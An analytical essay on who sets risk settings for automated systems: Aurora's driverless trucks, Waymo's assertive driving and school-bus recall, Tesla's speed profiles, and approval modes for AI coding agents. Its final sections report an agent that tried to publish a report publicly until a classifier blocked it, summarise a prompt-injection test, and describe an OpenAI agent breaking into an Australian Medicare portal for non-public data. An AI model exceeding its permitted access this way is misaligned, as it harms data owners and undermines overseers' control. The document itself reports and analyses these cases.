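A human driver chooses his own speed, up to whatever cap the carrier has set in the engine. On a driverless truck, software written and configured by a company sets the speed. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) gives no cruising speed, but it states that a new laser sensor with a range of one kilometre can give the truck more than 34 seconds to react at highway speeds. A truck covers a kilometre in 34.4 seconds at 65 mph and in 29.8 seconds at 75 mph, so Aurora apparently assumed 65 mph.

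Those 34 seconds only help with objects that the sensor can detect and the software correctly identifies. Uber's test car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, which was enough time to stop. A loaded truck can stop from 75 mph in about 165 metres, so an operator whose trucks can detect objects a kilometre ahead could use the longer range to drive faster instead of more safely.

The letter gives no following distance either, and no braking assumptions from which to calculate one. *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler* (Fung, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes how, on I-45, one truck let several cars in from a ramp and another changed lanes to leave space for a truck on the shoulder. Aurora has also livestreamed its trucks to the public since 2025 and presents this as transparency (Aurora, 2025). Viewers could estimate the gaps the trucks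 leave, but could not learn the rule that sets them or find out when Aurora changes it.

Aurora discloses more about weather. In late 2025 it had not yet cleared its trucks to drive alone in rain or heavy wind, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. By May 2026 it was preparing software for "more severe rain" and complicated roadworks, though it did not say how much rain would still stop a trip. A human driver judges the weather during the trip, sometimes with a dispatcher on the phone, and can slow down gradually. An operator of driverless trucks can set a limit in advance, without the pressure of a particular delivery. But that limit then applies to every truck on the route, and each time the company loosens it, it brings in revenue from trucks that would otherwise have been parked.

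Pulling over is difficult for a driverless truck because a stopped truck needs warning triangles on the road behind it, and no one is aboard to place them. The Department of Transportation recently allowed driverless trucks to use beacons mounted on the cab instead, as Fong (2026) notes in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* The operator still has to decide how serious a fault must be before the truck stops. A low threshold will delay more loads and leave more trucks on the shoulder, where other vehicles can hit them, while a high threshold will keep faulty trucks moving.

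A driver also inspects his truck before he sets off, and he may notice a soft tyre when he stops for fuel. Black's analysis of federal data links about 50 fatal truck crashes in 2024 to mechanical failure, so the number of deaths at stake is modest, but faults have more time to develop between checks when a truck runs day and night. Gatik has partnered with Goodyear to monitor its tyres. Aurora is testing refuelling by truck-stop staff and supervised runs through weigh stations. It advertises that its new sensors and computer will last a million miles, but the letter to shareholders gives no interval for inspecting the brakes or the rest of the truck.

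### What happens to the pressure to hurry

Unlike the driver who left the warehouse at 12:30, a driverless truck could keep to 65 mph and arrive at 8:30 p.m., because no law would require it to stop at 8:00. Samsara, which sells electronic logs, now lets carriers record driverless segments without counting the hours against any driver, according to a FreightWaves report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*.

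The change is much larger on longer trips. Fort Worth to Phoenix, one of the routes Aurora is selling, is roughly 1,000 miles. The times below exclude fuel stops and traffic but include the human driver's ten hours off and 30-minute break.

| | Speed | Time for 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| One human driver | 75 mph | 23 h 50 min |
| One human driver | 65 mph | 25 h 53 min |
| Driverless truck | 65 mph | 15 h 23 min |
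| Driverless truck | 55 mph | 18 h 11 min |

A driverless truck traveling at 55 mph would arrive more than five hours before a human driver traveling at 75 mph, with 46 percent less kinetic energy. Operators could therefore give up some of the time they save to improve safety and still offer customers faster service than they get now. They are unlikely to do so once several of them compete on the same route, because a slow driverless truck would lose business to a faster one.

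Drivers' mileage pay disappears too, but the operator is paid by the mile instead. According to the Chinese financial site 中财网 (2026, *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光*), Aurora aims to charge more than $2 a mile when it runs the trucks itself, holding the operating authority and carrying the insurance. From 2027 it plans to move customers to a subscription at more than $0.85 a mile, under which they buy and manage the trucks. Hirschbach, a carrier, has signed a memorandum of understanding for 500 trucks. Aurora did not say in its announcement to shareholders whether it or Hirschbach would choose those trucks' speed.

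At $2 a mile and 65 mph, a driving hour brings in $130, so a three-and-a-half-hour wait at a warehouse could cost Aurora $455 in revenue. Aurora bears that loss as the operator, while no driver loses a morning's pay or is tempted to catch up. Such losses will become more frequent as its trucks start going to customers' own docks, which Aurora expects to provide most of its 2026 revenue. Its trucks for the carrier Werner already average more than 4,000 miles a week, which takes over 60 hours of driving at 65 mph. Fong adds that tighter rules on foreign drivers' licences and English have left carriers short of drivers and raised spot prices, so an idle truck is unusually expensive now.

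Higher speeds would also increase revenue. Aurora expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year. If a higher top speed let them cover 15 percent more miles, they would earn another $12 million before fuel costs. But faster trucks burn more fuel, and Fung reports that diesel prices rose 62 percent between late February and October. For now, the price of fuel may limit speed more than any rule about driverless trucks does.

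The strongest pressure is probably on the pace of expansion. In the first quarter of 2026, Aurora had revenue of $1 million and an operating loss of $244 million. At the end of June it had nearly $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments, and had used $225 million of operating cash in three months. It had also promised all 200 of its planned trucks to customers, which meant going from about 25 trucks to 200 in a single quarter. This gives Aurora a strong incentive to declare a new route, truck or rain limit ready as soon as it can. Aurora makes that judgement through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It planned to remove the observer once it had completed the safety case for the new trucks, according to Arizona Technology Council's *aurora expands driverless trucking service*.

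Driverless trucks do not eliminate fatigue, because people still watch them and help them remotely. Black writes that the first operations are deliberately cautious and expensive, with more people monitoring from afar or riding along than the companies intend to keep. The number of trucks per remote worker is therefore another choice that affects risk, and companies have an obvious commercial reason to raise it. Uber made a similar saving when it cut its test crews from two people to one.

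### Better software or better rules

The companies argue that software with lasers, radar and cameras on every side drives better than a person who gets tired, distracted or impatient. Black supports this with figures showing that crashes involving heavy trucks killed about 4,100 people in 2024, and that truck drivers were probably responsible in crashes that killed about 800 of them. Perfect driving by every truck would therefore prevent roughly a fifth of the deaths directly. Preventing more would depend on the software avoiding other people's mistakes, which it may well do, since it can detect a careless driver earlier and brake sooner. Black also thinks the market will make companies operate safely, because one without a near-spotless record would not survive.

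Benjamin Fong, who writes about trucking and labour, objects to treating safety as a technical problem at all, though he doesn't dispute that the sensors have improved enormously. He argues that safe roads come from "a regulatory environment supported by social investments", and blames much of the industry's poor safety record on small carriers that break basic rules and soon disappear.

Fong is partly right. J.B. Hunt's crashes halved without any new driving technology, and a better sensor would not have corrected Uber's braking delay or its cut in staff. But his argument depends on regulation having a stronger record than it does, since neither electronic logs nor Ontario's speed limiters have clearly reduced crashes.

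Driverless trucks also weaken his complaint about small carriers. A regulator can't watch hundreds of thousands of drivers, but it could examine the settings of four or five companies if it had the power to demand them. The companies' claim that their trucks are safer is plausible but, after 440,000 miles, unproven. Their claim that safety is purely technical is wrong even if the trucks drive very well. Engineers can measure the risk of driving a truck at 65 or 75 mph, or in light or heavy rain, but those measurements can't determine how much of that risk other motorists should bear for faster deliveries.

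### What restrains an operator now

Texas, like Arizona, has laws favourable to driverless trucks, though a 2025 state law, Senate Bill 2807, requires companies to get authorisation from the motor vehicle department before running driverless vehicles commercially. At the federal level, the best-known safety document is the voluntary self-assessment, in which a developer describes its approach to safety. The government has invited companies to publish these since 2017, but it neither requires nor approves them, and each company decides how much detail to give. Kodiak published its 2026 edition in December, shortly before its planned highway runs. A self-assessment is a public commitment, which has some value after a crash, but it doesn't prevent a company from operating its trucks.

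California is stricter than Texas. On 28 April 2026 it lifted its ban on testing automated vehicles above 10,000 pounds, and in August it gave its first permits to Aurora and Kodiak. A safety driver must stay behind the wheel, and trucks may not test on roads with limits of 25 mph or below, except on a direct route between destinations (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). In its July results, Aurora (2026) described California as having joined the states that permit "the deployment of driverless trucks", which makes the change sound more complete than it is, since the August permits allow only testing with a driver.

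On 5 August the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, asked a court in Alameda County to repeal these rules. The union argues that the state skipped a required study of the economic effects and did not properly weigh the risk to other road users. The case was still open when Popa wrote in mid-August.

Congress could override California's rules. Vince Fong, a California congressman (not the critic of the same name), has proposed a national framework for driverless trucks that would displace state laws. His proposal is now part of the Build America 250 Act, a transport bill that was still before Congress at the end of September. A separate bill, H.R. 10033, would require operators of automated vehicles to answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds and clear a scene within two minutes, which would in effect set a minimum for remote staffing. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous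 & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reported on 1 November that the bill was stuck in committee with no cosponsors.

Insurance and lawsuits are therefore the main remaining checks on how the operator trades safety for speed. Aurora has assets worth suing for, so it should take more of the harm into account than a small carrier that can pay little beyond its compulsory $750,000 of cover. Insurers can charge more for a risky setting if they know about it, though they have few crashes to base a price on. The operator's own recordings should also show what the truck's sensors detected and which settings were in force, whereas similar evidence seldom exists for a human driver's decisions.

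The ordinary cost of crashes may still be too small to deter an operator from running its trucks faster. At the national rate, 200 trucks covering 45 million miles a year would have about 0.8 fatal crashes. If a faster setting doubled that, the extra cost would be around $3 million a year in 2005 dollars, or perhaps $5 million now, based on the average of $3.8 million per fatal crash that Faulkiner and Belzer cite. The extra revenue would be $12 million before fuel costs. The threat of an exceptional verdict, or of losing customers after a notorious crash, is a much stronger deterrent. But a company that will run out of money unless it grows has less to lose from a disaster than its size suggests.

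The Supreme Court extended liability further in 2026, ruling in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II* that freight brokers, who match loads with carriers, can be held liable for crashes by the carriers they book. Fong reports that C.H. Robinson, the largest broker, has since lost a $604 million suit. A victim still has to prove that the broker chose the carrier carelessly, which would be difficult if the carrier ran driverless trucks with no previous crashes. Brokers may therefore move freight from small carriers with bad records to driverless operators. The ruling also gives brokers a reason to ask how the trucks drive. Uber Freight, a broker that is already an Aurora customer, could insist on knowing the trucks' speed and following distance before it books a load, but other drivers on I-45 have no way to demand this information.

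## Waymo's more assertive driving and Tesla's speed profiles

Robotaxis raise the same question as driverless trucks, but they drive among pedestrians and cyclists and operate on a much larger scale. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gave about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September 2026 (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In 2025 Waymo made its cars drive more assertively, without giving passengers a choice of driving style. Tesla lets buyers pick a style from a menu.

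### Waymo's change of style

When a Waymo car reached a four-way stop at the same moment as another car, it used to always let the other go first, the reporter Katherine Bindley recalls in a WUKY radio interview, *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* By June 2025 the cars had become more assertive. SFist, a San Francisco news site, described them starting to roll forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing.

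Bindley (2025) collected more examples in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* for the Wall Street Journal. One driver watched two Waymos change lanes at the same time in a tunnel. Another Waymo left a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. A pedestrian said a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he passed in front of it. Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid them downtown because one once got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now thinks they drive as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass other cars closely enough to alarm her.

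Waymo made the change on purpose. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive", and that this was "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco". He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, when a delivery truck blocks a lane beside a double yellow line, a driver isn't supposed to cross the line or obstruct traffic, but most people would go round the truck. Waymo's cars now do so too. SFist reports that his colleague David Margines also argued that assertive driving helps safety, because other drivers can better predict a car that behaves as they expect.

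Some of Waymo's assertive driving is easier to defend than the rest. Going around a parked truck helps everyone stuck behind the Waymo, and the risk is small if the oncoming lane is clear. Pulling away just behind a pedestrian saves the passenger a second or two, but leaves the pedestrian less room if he drops something and turns back. Waymo also gains, because a car that finishes trips sooner can carry more passengers in a day.

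People outside Waymo can't easily tell which behaviour is deliberate. Waymo says its cars are designed to respect the rules of the road. When police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn, a Waymo employee apologised through the car's speaker and promised to look into it. The apology suggests the turn was a fault, but the officers had only the employee's word for it. Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) describes cars that still freeze at minor obstacles and cause traffic jams, despite the more assertive style.

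### What the crash figures can show

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers. The latest version covers 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with NHTSA. The human figures come from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

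| Vehicles in crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference | Difference in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −94% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −90% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −84% |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where average human drivers would have been in about 58. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human rate because police never hear about an estimated 32 percent of them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. Waymo's cars have not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

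Outside researchers have found a similar advantage. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile and 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The researchers counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. In San Francisco, the reduction in all such crashes was only 35 percent. The data run from 2021 to 2024, before Waymo's cars began driving more assertively.

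Waymo's latest figures include roughly the first year of the new driving style, but they combine data from every software version since the service began. Subtracting earlier figures can give a rough estimate for the later period. The newsletter Understanding AI reported Waymo's airbag crashes up to June 2025, when the change was only weeks or months old.

| | Up to June 2025 | July 2025 – June 2026 |
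|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 96 million | about 175 million |
| Airbag crashes involving a Waymo | 34 | about 46 |
| Expected with human drivers | 159 | about 278 |
| Reduction | 79% | about 83% |

The rate fell by about a quarter, from 0.35 to 0.26 crashes per million miles. With so few crashes, the true change could plausibly be anything from a halving to a rise of about 15 percent. NHTSA relaxed its rules on reporting minor crashes in June 2025, but Waymo (2025) expected no effect on the airbag figures. The company also made other software improvements and entered new areas over that year. The figures therefore rule out a large increase in crashes, but they can't show whether assertive driving made the cars safer, as Margines believes, or somewhat more dangerous.

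Raw crash counts are even less useful for this. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled, but the fleet had grown so much that the crash rate per mile fell.

Rear-end crashes would be a better test of the claim about predictability. They account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes, against an expected 169 for human drivers, whereas its injury crashes at intersections are down by 96 percent. Understanding AI read the reports on the 45 Waymo crashes between mid-February and mid-August 2025 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 26 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo. If hesitant driving caused some of these, a more decisive style should reduce them, but it would not help much in the cases where the Waymo was waiting at a red light.

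Waymo also can't determine how assertive its cars should be by comparing their crash rate with that of human drivers. Suppose the new style had raised injury crashes by 20 percent, from 0.67 to 0.80 per million miles. Waymo's rate would still be 79 percent below the human rate, but its cars would have been in about 23 more injury crashes over 175 million miles. A very safe operator can therefore give up some safety for speed without much change in how it compares with human drivers. To detect this, a regulator would have to compare each version of the software with the previous one. Waymo does this internally before a release but does not include the comparison in its published crash figures.

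### One update for the whole fleet

In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses. A US school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers must wait. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after an incident in Georgia, and inferred from the fleet's mileage that there had probably been others (*ODI Resume*, 2025). By late November the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 incidents.

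Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains the company's account, says the software already tried to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how it predicted what other road users would do. Together, these features could make a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. The report does not link the fault to the assertive style.

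All 3,067 cars in the driverless fleet had the fault. Waymo first saw the behaviour on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. Companies often send an update to a few cars first, which is a good way to catch common faults, but one that appears only near a stopped school bus may not show up until thousands of cars have the update.

The correction also reached every car. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. There had been no collisions. Nobody could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that Austin recorded thousands of such violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers.

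But the violations continued. Waymo believed that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), while the district reported five more cases in November. Education Week (2026) put the Austin total at 23 by late January. One of these cases followed a remote assistant's error, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. No update to the driving software could have corrected the assistant's answer, though Waymo could change when the car prompts an assistant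 and how much it relies on the reply.

NHTSA is now examining whether the fix worked. On 9 November 2026 it opened a query into 2,895 cars because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, St-Pierre (2026) reports Waymo's response that it has received no school-bus citation since March. Both accounts can be true if a later change solved the problem.

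A company can also reduce risk across its fleet before it fully understands a fault. In 2026 Waymo found that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. NHTSA records that every affected car had these changes by 20 April. Similarly, Waymo restricted freeway driving after its cars entered closed construction zones on freeways, according to another NHTSA recall notice.

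School districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked for a similar limit, a pause in driverless rides during school pick-up and drop-off times. In a November 2025 email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked whether Waymo would agree (Topka, 2025). The 12 January incident happened at 7:55 a.m., so at least some cars were still running at drop-off time. Waymo could reply that a pause would have put some passengers into human-driven cars, whose drivers also pass school buses. But pausing for a few hours a day would have been a minor disruption compared with what might happen if the next fix failed, and the people asking for it were responsible for the children.

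Caution can also fail across a whole fleet. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first. So many cars asked at once that the staff fell behind, and cars blocked intersections until the company suspended the service. Asking for help is sensible for one car at one broken light, but it works badly when hundreds of cars need the same few people at once, which human drivers never do. Waymo responded with another fleet-wide update, designed to help its cars recognise a power cut and proceed more decisively. The episode somewhat supports Ludwick's view that hesitant cars can do harm.

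### Tesla's profiles

In the cars Tesla sells, its driving software is called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and the person in the driver's seat must watch the road and remains legally responsible. Tesla also uses its driving software in robotaxis, which it operates itself, though some carry a human safety monitor.

Tesla's speed profiles are a feature of its supervised cars. By the end of October 2025 the profiles, starting with the gentlest, were Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. A faster profile also makes the car change lanes more often. Early users reported that Mad Max went well above the speed limit, and NHTSA contacted Tesla for more information. The agency said that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic law.

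Tesla's speed profiles involve a bigger choice than the one Waymo made, because they also change the car's speed. Waymo says its cars follow the speed limit, so its new style mostly affects how long they wait and how much room they leave.

Regulators have intervened in Tesla's driving profiles before. An earlier version of the software offered three profiles, and Tesla warned that the most assertive one might perform rolling stops, in which the car doesn't halt completely at a stop sign. The car could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph, but only where the speed limit was 30 mph or less and the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. After NHTSA objected, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in February 2022 and switched the feature off with an update. Tesla knew of no crashes, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said there had been no safety issue.

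Many people roll through stop signs under looser conditions than those. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she does it herself, but "only" when it is safe, and that she doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge the risk. But Tesla had written the violation into software for tens of thousands of cars, and its safeguards depended on the cameras detecting everyone nearby. A full stop gives the system and the person supervising it more time to detect someone the cameras missed at first.

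In October 2025, shortly before Mad Max appeared, NHTSA opened a much larger investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with the supervised software. It had 58 reports of traffic violations, including cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road, and these reports involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. They concern apparent mistakes rather than a driving style that customers chose. The reports are also allegations, and the investigation may end without finding a defect.

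The evidence about Tesla's robotaxis is thinner still. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a member of the public petitioned the agency in September 2026, alleging that the robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones and linking to three videos. NHTSA opened a review of an estimated 1,000 vehicles on 9 October, with no crashes or injuries reported. A few days later, Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reported that the agency had not decided whether to begin a full investigation.

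If the allegation is right, speeding saved the car very little time. Driving a quarter of a mile at 30 mph instead of 20 saves 15 seconds, but the car has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy as it passes the school. It would also matter whether Tesla chose that speed or the software failed to recognise the school zone, because a company can correct a recognition error and still defend its judgement, but would struggle to defend a deliberate setting. In either case, Tesla could not pass the responsibility to a customer, because there was no driver in the car.

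### Whether customers should choose

There is a reasonable case for letting the person in a supervised car choose how fast it drives. Drivers have always chosen their own speed, often above the limit. They value time and comfort differently, and the same person may want to drive gently with a sleeping child and briskly to the airport. A car that drives much slower than surrounding traffic can also provoke risky overtaking. And if the software drives too slowly, its owner may switch it off and drive manually, which could be more dangerous than letting it drive a little faster. That last argument works only if the fast profile, with a human supervising, is safer than the same person driving without it. Tesla would need to publish crash rates for each profile to support that claim.

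A Tesla customer who chooses a speed profile also bears some of the risk, because he is in the car and his licence and insurance are at stake, and he can take over the driving. A robotaxi passenger has far less control, so offering a choice of speeds in a robotaxi would be harder to justify.

Cyclists, pedestrians and people in other cars share the risk but get none of the saved time. They have no way to ask the customer in the car behind them to switch from Mad Max to Chill. Like the truck driver who speeds after a late start, the customer bears only part of the harm. If he is in a modern car with airbags, he may suffer no physical harm when it hits a pedestrian. He also probably doesn't know how much risk he is adding, since a name like Hurry gives him no estimate of it.

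Letting customers choose a speed profile can also blur responsibility. The customer picks the profile, but Tesla decides how each one drives and sets the limits of the fastest, and it can change both with an update. After a crash, the company can point to the customer's choice, and the customer can reply that he only selected an option the company had built. Under current law, most of the responsibility falls on the person in the driver's seat. That makes sense for his failure to watch the road, but less sense for a following distance he was never shown as a number.

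It would help to separate the profile settings that mainly affect the people inside the car from those that put others at risk. A customer can reasonably choose how gently the car accelerates on an empty road, or whether it takes a longer route to avoid a difficult turn. But customers should choose top speed, following distance and behaviour at crosswalks only within limits they can't change. The 2022 recall imposed one such limit, on rolling stops.

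Waymo's method avoids some of these problems because one company is responsible for one driving style, and outsiders can compare its crash record with that of human drivers. But people outside the car have no more say in how it drives than they do with Tesla. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, and on those miles an assertive manoeuvre can injure only people outside the car.

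## Approval settings for software agents

People who use AI agents for coding and office work face a choice similar to that of Tesla's customers, who pick a driving style from a menu. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by itself, for example by editing files, running commands or sending messages. The most important risk setting is how much the agent may do before a person has to approve. Waiting for approval slows the work, but without approvals more of the agent's mistakes take effect.

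### From asking every time to running unattended

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, offers the full range of approval settings. At the strictest level, it asks for approval before running each command or changing a file. Anthropic calls this level "purposefully conservative" in *Auto mode for Claude Code* and concedes that users can't start a large task and walk away.

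A user can loosen the setting with allow-rules, which list actions the agent may take without asking. A rule can be narrow, such as permission to run one test program, or broad enough to let the agent run any code it writes. The user can also turn off all prompts with an option called "dangerously-skip-permissions". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another option, a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools so that they can do little damage. A sandbox is safe but takes work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability.

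The developer, here Anthropic, chooses the default approval setting. An employer can replace that default for its whole staff, as Garner Health did for 550 employees, and can remove some options. Within those limits, an individual user can change the setting with a keystroke. Like a robotaxi company, the employer is the operator, but it shares control of the setting with the developer and the user.

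### Approving without reading

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The security newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an earlier figure of 93 percent in *The human in the loop illusion*. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, so they do object when there is something worth reading.

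Many users have stopped approval requests from appearing. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for commands. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any command and another 43 percent had rules that were nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off.

Users also give agents more latitude as they gain experience. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. They seem to supervise by watching and stepping in rather than approving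 actions in advance, which is reasonable if they are in fact watching. Part of the rise in running without approval has other explanations. The default required approval for everything, so new users may not have changed it yet, and people who reach 750 sessions are probably those who trusted the agent most to begin with.

The best evidence on whether people read what they approve comes from an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of such commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Uber's safety driver in Tempe similarly failed to notice a hazard in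 time while monitoring an automated car.

The testers had less to lose than someone working on their own company's systems, so the figure in ordinary use may be higher than 13.6 percent. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, because the stakes did not change.

### An automatic reviewer

Anthropic's main response is auto mode, in which a classifier (a separate automated check), rather than the user, reviews each action. It is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review.

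In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier, which is meant for actions like this, blocked the attempt, and the agent asked the user what to do. A tired user could easily have approved the publication, because the request would have looked like another attempt at the same upload.

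Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and small-team plans from 14 August 2026, and in late October it began extending the default to most of its other apps. Large customers had more time to review the change before it reached them. Like a Waymo update, a new default changes the balance between speed and safety for many users at once, but users who had already chosen a different default kept it unless they agreed to switch.

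In the testers' experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that the humans missed. The humans caught six of the 116 that the classifier missed, or about one in 20, so requiring a person's approval as well would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Its staff used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, much as carriers chose whether to fit speed limiters, and may have chosen manual approval for their riskiest work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage for that mode would be lower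 even if it were no safer.

Anthropic also paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and files could hijack an agent.

| Agent and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code, no checks | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex, no checks | 19.03% |

Auto mode made little difference in this test because Anthropic's newest models resisted nearly every attack without it. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, Auto-review, cut successful attacks on OpenAI's model by about two thirds. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so the rate of successful attacks may now be different.

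All of these figures come from Anthropic, which gains when customers let its agent run for longer. The experiment's result is so lopsided that this interest probably doesn't change the conclusion. An automatic check is better than a person who approves almost everything, but it may not be better than one who reads carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

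### What a check is worth

Suppose an agent is about to take an action that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $5,000 loss. The expected loss is $0.50. An employee whose time costs $60 an hour needs 20 seconds to check the action, which costs $0.33. The check is worth making if it prevents at least two thirds of the expected loss.

If the company bore only 40 percent of the loss and customers or strangers bore the rest, its own expected loss would be $0.20. Even a perfect check would save the company only that much, which is less than the check costs.

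| Share of harm the check catches | Saved for everyone | Saved for the company | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.50 | $0.20 | $0.33 |
| 80% | $0.40 | $0.16 | $0.33 |
| 13.6%, as in the experiment | $0.07 | $0.03 | $0.33 |

If a careful reviewer catches 80 percent of problems, the check is worth making for society as a whole, but the company loses money on it because other people bear part of the harm it prevents. This is the same kind of external cost as in the truck driver example, though the amounts here are measured in cents.

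A 20-second check by a reviewer as inattentive as the testers costs more than it saves, even counting everyone's losses. A reflexive click that takes two seconds costs about 3 cents, which is less than the 7 cents it saves for everyone but slightly more than the company's share of that saving. Often, though, the main loss from a request is the time the agent sits idle until somebody notices it.

Checking fewer actions can make safety checks worthwhile for the company again. Suppose a classifier selects one action in 100 for a person to check, and those actions account for 89 percent of the expected loss. Each selected action carries an average expected loss of $44.50, of which the company bears $17.80. A 20-second check saves the company more than it costs even if it catches only 2 percent of the harm, and the employee is more likely to read the requests because there are far fewer of them.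 Real classifiers may separate risky from safe actions less well, since the 89 percent comes from commands that were obviously dangerous. But the margin is wide enough that even a mediocre classifier would help.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where the Australian government publishes data on health spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It entered the website early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

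The direct harm was small. The portal held aggregate figures, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Officials closed the portal, which researchers used heavily, and moved the data to more secure systems. OpenAI later named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed that month, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026).

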